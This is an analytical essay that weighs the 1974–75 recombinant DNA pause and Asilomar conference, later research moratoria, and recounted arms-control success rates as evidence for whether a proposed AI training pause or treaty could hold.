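A moratorium is an agreed or imposed pause on a kind of research or use. People who want one for AI often say that scientists have managed it before. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute with more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not all agree quickly.

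The letter supports its case with one historical claim, that society has "hit pause on other technologies" that could have been catastrophic. A footnote lists human cloning, human germline modification (changing DNA that children will inherit), gain-of-function research (altering viruses or other microbes to learn how dangerous they could become) and eugenics. It includes no dates or account of who stopped doing what.

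These examples are weaker precedents than they look in a list. The US government paused funding for gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, so the pause had ended more than five years before the letter came out. Germline modification went ahead in 2018, with the gene-edited babies that Vermeer describes. Few people wanted reproductive cloning in the first place, as Sandberg noted. Eugenics was a programme for controlling who has children, so its decline is hard to compare with a pause on training AI models. In none of these examples were large companies already racing to sell the product.

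The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for an AI pause does not mention the best-known scientific pause. In 1974 molecular biologists agreed to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, cites Asilomar as a precedent. In its account, scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, agreed on rules and went on to make huge progress. But they had halted only a few kinds of experiment, and the rules relied heavily on a government agency's funding.

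### How biologists paused recombinant DNA research

The worry about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a planned experiment to a summer course. She hoped to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer genes. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) tells the story in detail. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it issued its rules on recombinant DNA, so he was partly writing about his own work.

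In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the result into *E. coli*. Their enzyme made the joining easy, and somebody called out that they could now combine any DNA. On the last morning the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974.

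The group published its proposal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), in *Science* that July. Berg, Boyer, Cohen, James Watson and seven others asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria or other cells. The signers asked colleagues to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to set up a committee and draft guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

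Berg later told Discover that the group had picked out only three experiments, counting drug resistance and toxins separately. He saw no harm in putting *E. coli* genes back into *E. coli*, which he thought anyone could do in a kitchen sink.

The meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 from the news media, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Attendance was by invitation, and federal agencies paid for it. Working groups proposed levels of danger and precautions to match. Each speciality suspected the others of restricting its work unfairly. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident. One of them, Roger Dworkin, alarmed the audience by remarking that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the rules.

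The organisers stayed up that night to draft a statement. In the morning the participants agreed by a large majority that the pause was over and that work should resume with safeguards, though they still ruled out some experiments. Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Watson and Cohen, who had signed the letter that started the pause. The next day a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

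NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how they worked. The guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). They also assigned a level of biological containment, which limited what the bacteria could do if they escaped. The middle biological level required strains so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

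These rules lasted much longer than the pause. Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978, nearly four years after Asilomar. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists the later steps. In January 1980 NIH lowered the precautions for many experiments with the *E. coli* strain K-12, which about 80% of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and another scientist proposed turning the rules into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

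Asilomar is a precedent for both a voluntary pause of about seven months on a few types of experiment and several years of rules that a funder could enforce. Advocates of an AI pause usually want to attribute Asilomar's results to the voluntary pause.

### Why the scientists complied

According to the National Library of Medicine, scientists "universally observed" the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. There is better evidence that some scientists gave up work they wanted to do. A month after the letter appeared, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent its signers a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop experiments he was already running, and distributed hundreds of copies. No rule required this of him, since NIH didn't set up its committee until October, and no rule had made Berg postpone his SV40 work in 1971. Both men may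 have cared what their colleagues would think, but their restraint was still voluntary.

NIH funding mattered more for the guidelines that followed than for the pause itself. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who ignored its guidelines. Even during the pause, a scientist considering breaking it would have known that the letter had asked NIH to write the rules. The guidelines had force because NIH both funded and regulated the research, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff considered a conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

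To tell whether compliance came from conscience or concern about funding, we need cases where the funder had little power, such as private companies. Johnson reports that most companies chose to comply with the guidelines, which didn't bind them. But Congress was considering bills that would have covered them, so their compliance may not have been voluntary restraint.

An earlier NIH arrangement is a counterexample. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the agency, worried about hybrid viruses that contained SV40 genes, and he persuaded NIH to ask outside researchers to sign a memorandum before they received samples. Fredrickson mentions in a footnote that a number of them signed but did not comply with it. These researchers worked in the same field in the same years, so good intentions did not always ensure compliance, even with a written promise.

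The threat of legislation probably did little to start the pause, because the first congressional hearing in Johnson's chronology took place in April 1975, two months after Asilomar. The threat may have done more to produce agreement at the meeting. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks the participants accepted rules because they feared that the federal government would impose harsher ones. Fredrickson likewise recalls that the evening with the lawyers made the scientists determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The timing of their vote, the next morning, is consistent with this.

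Bills followed in 1977 and 1978. Some would have licensed laboratories, and at least one would have stopped the research until the risks were assessed. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor of the House or Senate. Johnson reports that several states and local governments adopted ordinances, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong about local government when it says that no federal, state or local proposal became law. Politicians rather than scientists asked for a second moratorium. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Harvard and MIT stopped their P3 work at the request of the Cambridge city council, which later let it resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

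The danger also turned out to be smaller than many had feared. By 1977 researchers no longer saw a serious risk that *E. coli* K-12 would become a dangerous germ. We therefore can't credit the pause with preventing a disaster, because there may have been none to prevent. As the fear faded, NIH loosened the rules, which made compliance easier, so nobody found out whether biologists would have tolerated strict rules for twenty years.

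*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows how closely the moratorium overlapped with the commercialization of gene cloning. Cohen reported the cloning method to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before *Science* published the call for a pause that he had signed. Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

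Yi concludes that these races offer little evidence of effective regulation. That may be too harsh, because we can't infer from one known breach how many laboratories obeyed. But the breach happened where the potential reward was unusually large, which is the situation that matters most for AI. Cobb adds that if the patent application had become widely known before the meeting, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked self-serving.

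A government could also ignore the scientists' agreement. The Soviet Union sent well-regarded biologists to Asilomar who hid their ties to its secret biological weapons work, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). Baltimore had opened the meeting by setting military uses aside, since the new Biological Weapons Convention seemed to deal with them. The episode shows that scientists can agree almost unanimously while a state represented at their meeting runs a secret weapons program, though it doesn't show that Soviet laboratories broke the seven-month pause.

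The records suggest that scientists' own concern started the pause, while NIH's money and the fear of outside regulation did much to sustain the rules that replaced it. It is impossible to tell from one case how much each factor contributed, because all three pushed in the same direction after 1975.

### What critics and defenders of Asilomar dispute

Historians and social scientists have objected less to Asilomar's safety rules than to who wrote them. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls the meeting "near-mythic" and argues that its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Hurlbut thinks this idea may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has bred distrust in the long run. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy says the meeting reinforced the belief that only people with scientific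 expertise should guide the rules for a controversial technology.

The record of the meeting supports these complaints. Besides military uses, Baltimore ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research, but didn't. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants received copies on the third day and never formally discussed it.

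*CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warns against looking back to a mythic "Asilomar-in-memory" when deciding about gene editing. The Asilomar meeting excluded the hardest questions, which made agreement within four days more likely, so its success is weak evidence that scientists could agree on those questions too.

Fredrickson replies that people should judge Asilomar by what the participants knew in 1975. He would exclude both the absence of later disasters and the discoveries and medicines that followed. This is a fair way to judge whether the scientists behaved responsibly, but the later history is what matters for deciding whether a pause on AI would work.

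Other defenders point to results. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the conference began an exceptional era for science and for public discussion of science policy. The National Library of Medicine credits a common set of rules with helping research move forward safely and easing public fears. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that recent events seem to show scientists can't regulate themselves, but argue from the history of the first NIH guidelines that they can.

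Critics and defenders of the meeting are partly judging it by different outcomes, since it can have produced workable laboratory rules and still have left the public out. The defence is weaker when it calls the result "self-regulation", because a federal agency issued the guidelines, funded most of the research they covered and could withdraw funding from anyone who disobeyed. Even if that counts as self-regulation, AI companies would need a similar agency to copy it.

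### Three later attempts to hold back research

The US pause on gain-of-function research, from 2014 to 2017, began when the government stopped funding certain experiments. A funder can impose this kind of pause without consensus among researchers, since those who depend on grants can't easily continue without them. But it directly affects only government-funded work, and the end of a grant doesn't prove that nobody did the experiment with other money. Cobb says this research has no commercial implications, so private investors had little reason to fund it. Baskin and colleagues list the pause among the events that make self-regulation look like a failure, although it also shows how much a funder can do alone.

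Heritable human genome editing is the clearest case of someone defying a call for restraint. Scientists called for a halt before 2018, a researcher in China went ahead, and new calls for a halt followed. According to Cobb, a series of international summits, the latest in 2023, came to oppose the technique, which is illegal in most countries. Selection bias also affects the argument, sometimes made from the resulting births, that research moratoria are useless. A birth announcement makes headlines, but nobody counts the clinics and laboratories that could have tried the same thing and didn't.

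The debate over heritable editing continues. In November 2026 Wits University reported on a national dialogue in South Africa about when, if ever, the country should allow it. People may also get around national bans by paying for the procedure abroad. The United States prohibits three-person IVF, a different technique that uses an egg donor's mitochondria to avoid passing on certain diseases, but a recent investigation by the health news site STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to visitors.

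Mirror life would consist of organisms built from molecules that are mirror images of those found in nature. Mirror molecules might help to fight infections. In December 2024, however, dozens of leading researchers warned that a mirror microbe might be devastating because living things would have no defence against it. They gave this warning before anyone had a mirror organism to sell or to protect from restrictions. Cobb thinks this is the right time for such a debate, because a technology becomes very hard to restrict once large financial interests are involved.

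Two months after the warning, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference and discussed whether to ban mirror life or regulate research on it. Their interests varied so much that the organisers gave up on a single declaration. Instead, the organisers published every statement that roughly 10% or more of attendees endorsed. There were 27, including one that mirror life is not inevitable. In 1975, a much more uniform group had voted on one narrow subject, with only four or five people opposed. The later meeting's wider range of subjects explains much of the difference in agreement, but so does its wider range of attendees, which critics of the first meeting had wanted.

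The table compares these cases with the 1974 recombinant DNA pause and the AI letter, and it separates the pause from the rules that replaced it.

| Case | Duration | Coverage | Enforcer | Defection | Commercial reward | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | July 1974 to February 1975 | Two types of experiment, worldwide | None, apart from colleagues' opinion | No known breach | Distant, but Stanford sought a patent | Replaced by rules |
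| NIH guidelines | From 1976, looser from the end of 1978 | NIH-funded work, then all federally funded work | NIH and other funders | Breach in the insulin race | Growing fast | US laboratories still followed safety protocols from Asilomar in 2025 |
| Gain-of-function pause | 2014 to 2017 | Certain experiments with US government funding | US government, as funder | Other countries and private money lay outside it | None, according to Cobb | Virologists and critics still disagreed bitterly in 2025 |
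| Heritable genome editing | No fixed end | Editing that children would inherit | National laws in most countries | Births in China in 2018 | Possible demand from parents | South Africa was debating it in November 2026 |
| Mirror life | Warnings since December 2024 | Building mirror organisms | None | Not yet tested | Possible drugs from mirror molecules | Proposals for a ban or rules in 2025 |
| AI pause letter | At least six months requested | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | The labs, or governments if the labs refused | Developers trained more powerful models | Very large and immediate | Institute seeking a ban on superintelligence since 2025 |

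Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, is the source for the survival of the Asilomar protocols.

The table has too few cases, with too many differences between them, to show which factor matters most, but it does support some narrower conclusions. A public appeal by leading scientists is not enough to ensure restraint, because the births of 2018 followed one. Rules can survive some commercial reward, since the NIH guidelines remained in force after Genentech was founded. The moratorium with the best record of voluntary compliance was also one of the shortest and narrowest, so scientists may have complied as much because little was required of them as because they were responsible.

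### How one study chose its cases

A summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing suffering from new technology, searched more systematically for precedents for self-governance. The fellow looked for cases in which private actors, such as companies or academic communities, had coordinated to reduce a technology's risks with little government involvement. The fellow found 20 leads through internet searches, the literature and colleagues' suggestions, then spent an hour or two on each and scored it 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it involved a technology, and whether it dealt with harm to outsiders.

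The first two criteria counted double. A company-led effort on a technology that barely threatened outsiders would score (2 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 1) / 5 = 4.2, while a government-led effort on a technology that gravely threatened them would score (2 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 5) / 5 = 3.4. This weighting suits a study of self-governance, but the sample will tend to leave out cases where the government imposed the restraint, such as the gain-of-function pause.

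Seven cases seemed similar enough to AI, but the author dropped the creation of the Air Commerce Act for lack of information. The remaining six were the recombinant DNA episode, Szilárd's campaign for secrecy, attempts by biology journals to restrict risky papers, and efforts in synthetic biology, DNA manufacturing and nanotechnology.

The author used these cases to propose five factors that make self-governance more likely: a visible risk, the possibility that government will step in if scientists do nothing, a small field, help from gatekeepers such as journals, and support from respected scientists. The author presents these as tentative, and some of the contrasts are useful. Self-governance efforts failed in nanotechnology, which lacked a visible risk, and in synthetic biology, which lacked gatekeepers. Szilárd's campaign had no threat of regulation behind it, so such a threat can't be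 necessary.

But the study set out to explain why self-governance happens, and in all six of its cases somebody attempted it. Comparing them can show what separates better attempts from worse ones, but explaining why people attempt it at all would also require cases where scientists or companies faced a similar danger and did not try to govern themselves. The study's notion of success is also doubtful, because it ranks Szilárd's campaign and Asilomar as the two most successful cases, while Grace had judged Szilárd's success limited or ambiguous.

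The selection favored famous cases at several points. The two top cases were already familiar, and AI Impacts and MIRI had studied both. The author relied most on a single book about self-governance in science, so the list reflects that book's choice of cases. Four of the final six cases come from biology. Requests on two online forums for further examples brought few replies, as we'd expect if most people know the same few cases.

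The available records also affected which cases were found. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, suggests that genetic engineering may be the best-documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory, because it emerged when there were photocopiers, open-government laws and a public controversy. Fredrickson could listen to the original tapes of the Asilomar meeting and consult at least four books that describe it. A quiet agreement among a few chemical firms would have left no comparable records, and someone searching for an hour or two would probably have missed it.

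The author also dropped two criteria, complexity and conflicting interests, for lack of information. Interests conflict when some participants lose more than others by holding back, and an hour of research per case wasn't enough to score this. The study therefore compared the biologists of 1974 with today's AI companies without considering what may be the most important difference between them.

A good negative case was available from Asilomar itself. In January 1973, two years before the famous conference, about 100 scientists met there to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. Berg chose the participants. Researchers at the time handled viruses on open benches and drew up cultures by mouth, protected only by a plug of cotton. One participant argued that five or ten deaths might be a small loss if cancer could be controlled, and Watson said he couldn't accept that. The meeting produced safety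 precautions but no moratorium.

Few people cite the 1973 Asilomar meeting as a precedent for AI. It suggests that a small field, worried scientists and a respected organiser are not enough to produce a pause. One reasonable explanation is that the experts found no evidence that any known virus had caused human cancer, and some left reassured. They also worried about the cost of new safety facilities. To investigate which of these differences mattered, researchers would need to study both this meeting and the famous one in 1975.

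### Conditions for a pause that holds

The comparison suggests that scientists can keep to a short pause on a few clearly defined experiments when few people do the work, most of them depend on one funder, and the rewards for continuing are still distant. Longer restrictions require someone with the power to punish breaches. The evidence is one well-documented success, a funding pause that did not require scientists' consent, and a voluntary norm that one scientist broke, so the comparison is more useful for spotting when these conditions are missing than for designing a moratorium.

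AI meets some of the conditions. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that very few developers could train models beyond GPT-4, and that a limit on computing power could define which training runs to stop. But these developers have no common funder like NIH. The nearest substitute might be a government that licenses large training runs or controls the supply of advanced chips. The rewards are also immediate, and the Institute suspected that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue.

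The 1974 letter tied the recombinant DNA pause to the Asilomar meeting early the next year, and NIH could later loosen its rules because closer study showed that the danger was smaller than feared. If the dangers of AI don't turn out to be smaller, its rules will have to stay strict while profits grow, and the biologists never had to attempt that. In September 2025 the Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. That prohibition has no end date, so Asilomar is much better evidence for the six-month pause that the Institute first requested than for the prohibition.

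## Counts of arms control successes and failures

A handful of moratoria is too few to separate one cause from another, but arms control has a much longer record. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, examined whether states could agree to limit military uses of AI. Their table of past arms control attempts runs from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. It includes attempts that failed, which most catalogues of restrained technologies leave out.

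By this definition, an arms control attempt succeeds if it restrains what states develop, build, deploy or use, even if a few states cheat. An unspoken understanding therefore counts as a success if both sides kept it, but a treaty that every state signed and none obeyed is a failure.

### Recounting the table

The table has 44 rows.

| Outcome | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows, fire-tipped weapons and concealed weapons |
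| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, bombing of undefended cities, submarines (two rows) |
| Short-lived | 3 | Bombs dropped from balloons, Henry VIII's limits on guns, naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s |
| Collapsed | 3 | Missile defences, intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe |
| At least partly successful | 29 | Weapons in Antarctica, nuclear tests, blinding lasers |

Of the 41 attempts with known outcomes, 29 (71%) were at least partly successful; three others had unknown outcomes. Someone arguing for an AI treaty could quote that percentage in good faith.

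The success rate depends heavily on whether partial successes count. Of the 29 agreements counted as at least partly successful, Scharre and Lamberth call only 14 successful without reservation. The other 15 include seven that were "generally successful, with some exceptions" and two export control arrangements with "some success". Counting only the 14 gives a rate of 14 of 41, or 34%. Counting every agreement that worked, even if only for a while before it ended, gives 35 of 41, or 85%.

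The generous count can be defended because the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty held back both superpowers' missile defences for thirty years, and restraining AI for that long might be very valuable. The table treats temporary restraint inconsistently, though. Scharre and Lamberth call the Tokugawa shoguns' restrictions on guns successful but say that the missile treaty collapsed, even though both ended.

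Overlap between rows has little effect on the overall percentage. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 appears in two rows, one for weapons of mass destruction in space and one for weapons on the moon, and merging them gives 28 of 40, or 70%. Four regional treaties appear under both nuclear-free zones and nuclear tests, but the test row would remain without them because it also contains two global test bans. Five treaties between Washington and Moscow share a single row, and splitting them would give 33 of 45, or 73%.

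The overlaps reduce the independent evidence in the table. Eight rows go back at least partly to the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. The same governments negotiated the resulting agreements in the same political climate, and the First World War tested most of them at once.

Some bans covered places or weapons that few armed forces wanted. Scharre and Lamberth say that bans on weapons on the moon and in Antarctica succeeded only because there was a clear line to agree on and little military value in crossing it. Without those two and the ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed, 26 of the remaining 38 cases are successes, or 68%. Four more bans required states to give up little: those on saw-backed bayonets, on fragments that X-rays can't detect, on using the environment as a weapon, and on lasers that blind permanently (armies may still use lasers that dazzle). Removing these as well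 leaves 22 successes in 34 cases, or 65%.

That is a modest fall, but all seven of these rows are among the 14 unqualified successes. Only 7 of the 34 attempts in the rest of the table (21%) were unqualified successes. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want to control a weapon, and the recount supports this view.

The recount is also flawed, because it judges which weapons were unwanted after the outcomes are known. A weapon's value changes over time. States banned dropping bombs from balloons in 1899, when hardly anyone could have done it effectively, and the ban did not last once air power arrived. The seabed ban may not last either if navies find a use for the seabed.

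Negotiators can also reduce what members give up under a ban by writing exceptions into it. Members of the cluster munitions treaty agree never to use cluster munitions under any circumstances, but the treaty's definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions that meet certain other conditions. Australia made sure the text would not cover an anti-tank shell it wanted to keep. In a table with one row per treaty, this ban counts the same as one that made every member give up something useful.

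A less visible bias affects the three rows for restraint without any explicit agreement, which cover saw-backed bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. All three are successes, but a failure would be unlikely to appear in the table, because a failed tacit understanding looks like an ordinary arms race and nobody records the attempt. Another three rows cover written but non-binding agreements, all of which were also at least partly successful. That makes 6 out of 6 for informal arrangements, against 23 out of 34 for legally binding ones. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that legal status has "little to no bearing" on success. They may be right, since states have often broken binding treaties in wartime, but a table that omits failed informal understandings isn't enough to tell.

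### Outcomes judged too early

Scharre and Lamberth published their verdicts in October 2022, and three of them should already be reassessed. One covers the five treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, from SALT I in 1972 to New START, which took effect in 2011. They classed these treaties together as successful.

New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's podcast episode from that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August there was no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) quotes a Kremlin spokesman complaining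 in late September about the delay in starting talks. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a November summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this agreement does not limit anybody's weapons.

Scharre and Lamberth judge success by what states do, and the end of a treaty doesn't prove that either side has built more weapons. Until there is evidence of a build-up or of continued restraint, "unknown" is the most accurate entry for this row. That changes the rate from 71% to 70% (28 of 40). Moving the row to the collapsed treaties would lower it to 68%.

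The 1997 landmine treaty is harder to recode. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it, most recently Poland on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow that. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. That total is a poor measure of members' compliance because it includes casualties from other explosives left over from war and casualties in countries that never joined.

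The treaty had 164 members in 2022, so the five that left are about 3% of them. But many members had given up a weapon they weren't using. The five that left all border Russia, which gave them an unusually strong reason to want mines back after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Six NATO countries share a land border with Russia, and only Norway has stayed in the treaty, so the rate of departure among the members with the most obvious military reason to leave is five in six.

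Scharre and Lamberth anticipated the withdrawals from the mine ban treaty. They noted that Finland and Ukraine had talked of withdrawing as early as 2014, and that countries might come to doubt whether goodwill was worth giving up a useful weapon on their borders. They also credited the treaty with removing more than 53 million mines from arsenals. "Generally successful, with some exceptions" is still a fair description of the treaty as a whole, but it is misleading as a prediction of what a threatened country will do.

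Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) puts the treaty's membership at 124, one more than Scharre and Lamberth counted in 2022, so the total doesn't reflect the departure. A pessimistic recoding that counts both bans and New START as failures would give 26 of 41, or 63%.

| Way of counting | Successes | Known outcomes | Rate |
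|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2022 | 29 | 41 | 71% |
| Only unqualified successes | 14 | 41 | 34% |
| Also crediting agreements that worked and then ended | 35 | 41 | 85% |
| Outer Space Treaty counted once | 28 | 40 | 70% |
| Without the moon, Antarctica and the seabed | 26 | 38 | 68% |
| Also without four weapons that cost little to give up | 22 | 34 | 65% |
| New START recoded as collapsed | 28 | 41 | 68% |
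| Landmine and cluster munition bans recoded as well | 26 | 41 | 63% |
| All seven cheap bans dropped and all three rows recoded | 19 | 34 | 56% |

The count of successes depends far more on how success is defined than on disputes about particular cases. The three recent setbacks all stem from worsening relations between Russia and the West, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence against arms control. They are better evidence that agreements states make in calm times may not last when their members feel threatened. An AI treaty between rivals would have to survive such periods.

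### The attempts that never happened

The table includes only attempts at arms control, and recoding it can't change that. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is "the exception rather than the rule", and that they are asking why it succeeds in some instances rather than why it is rare. Their 71% is therefore the success rate among attempts. If there were another 100 weapons that states had never tried to limit, the share of weapons under some effective restraint would be 29 of 141, or 21%. The figure of 100 is invented, and a real one would depend on how finely we divide weapons into types.

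The missing cases can also hide a real cause, as Collier and Mahoney warned. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements don't need formal inspections to succeed. But states may rarely attempt to control weapons that would need intrusive inspections. If so, inspections could seem unimportant among the attempts that were made, even though the difficulty of inspecting prevents most attempts.

The researchers who took up the question of rarity are Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that states face a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch the other cheating. But the same information can show an enemy where to strike, and a state that expects this will prefer to keep arming. For a deal to be possible, there has to be some level of monitoring that satisfies both requirements:

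least monitoring that would catch serious cheating ≤ most monitoring that each state can safely allow

If the left side is larger than the right, no deal is acceptable, even when both states would gain from spending less on weapons. This could explain why states never negotiate over so many weapons, and why a change in technology might suddenly make an agreement possible. Satellites, for instance, let each superpower count the other's missiles without entering its territory.

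The missing cases don't undermine Scharre and Lamberth's conclusion about AI, because it concerns only what is possible. They think states may be able to limit specific military uses of AI, but that a ban on all military AI is impractical, partly because "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas". They point out that states restrained some uses of industrial chemistry without giving up chemistry.

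### A list that includes weapons nobody limited

Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on a list that starts from technologies instead of treaties. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sets out to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or a weapon platform since the industrial revolution, which it dates from 1760. A weapon is an object that injures people or damages equipment, and a platform, such as a ship or a rocket, carries weapons to a target. States must have put the technology into operational use, so prototypes don't count.

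Vaynman and Volpe left out four kinds of technology: components such as fuel pumps, technologies that improve other weapons (electricity, stealth), transport and communications used only for support, and methods of manufacture. They found candidates in existing lists of military and civilian technologies, then checked the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 to make sure they hadn't missed anything that states had limited. This gave them 24 technologies. Five had changed so much that they split each into two periods, which makes 29 cases.

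Starting with technologies brings in hypersonic vehicles, cyber weapons and others that no treaty limits.

Vaynman and Volpe then score each case on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. They judge it by a technology's physical appearance, how people develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. Battleships score high because merchant ships don't carry heavy guns or armour. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, judged by its range of uses and its cost. Nuclear technology is important but scores low because it has only a few uses and is usually separate from other technologies.

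If a technology's military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to see more to catch cheating, which raises the left side of the inequality. If the technology is widespread, an inspector who comes to look at one weapon will learn about many others, which lowers the right side.

| Military use | Range of uses | Cases | Agreements | How states checked on each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
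| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Mostly satellites and other intelligence, with inspections in later missile treaties |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 13, plus 3 that victors imposed on defeated countries | Intelligence, or inspections limited by place and time |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Intrusive inspections, or a ban only on visible battlefield use |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 | No effective verification |

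Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom row a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as flawed because of its verification problems.

States agreed on some limit in 19 of the 29 cases (66%), or 22 (76%) if we include the limits imposed on losers. The list was designed to include non-attempts, but it still produces a figure close to Scharre and Lamberth's because each entry is so broad. Fixed-wing aircraft count as a technology with an agreement because a few treaties capped their numbers in particular places, such as zones on either side of the border between Israel and Egypt. States went on building military aircraft nearly everywhere else. Vaynman and Volpe's outcome is also whether states reached an agreement, and on what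 terms. They don't try to measure how much restraint followed.

Their dataset is therefore better for comparing technologies than for estimating a success rate. The dead zone had agreements in 1 of 5 cases, compared with 18 of 24 elsewhere, if imposed limits are not counted as agreements.

### Does the dead zone explain the failures?

A pattern in 29 cases could have many causes, so the history of individual cases matters. Rockets are a useful case because they moved from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence knew where the Soviet space launch sites were, but the Soviet military used the same boosters and sites for its missiles. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused.

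By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. In the SALT talks the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites and a more equal balance of forces probably helped too. Vaynman and Volpe note that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the new ease of telling missiles from space rockets to differences between them, without emphasizing better cameras. This is good evidence that the change in the rockets mattered, but we can't tell how much because all three changes came at about the same time.

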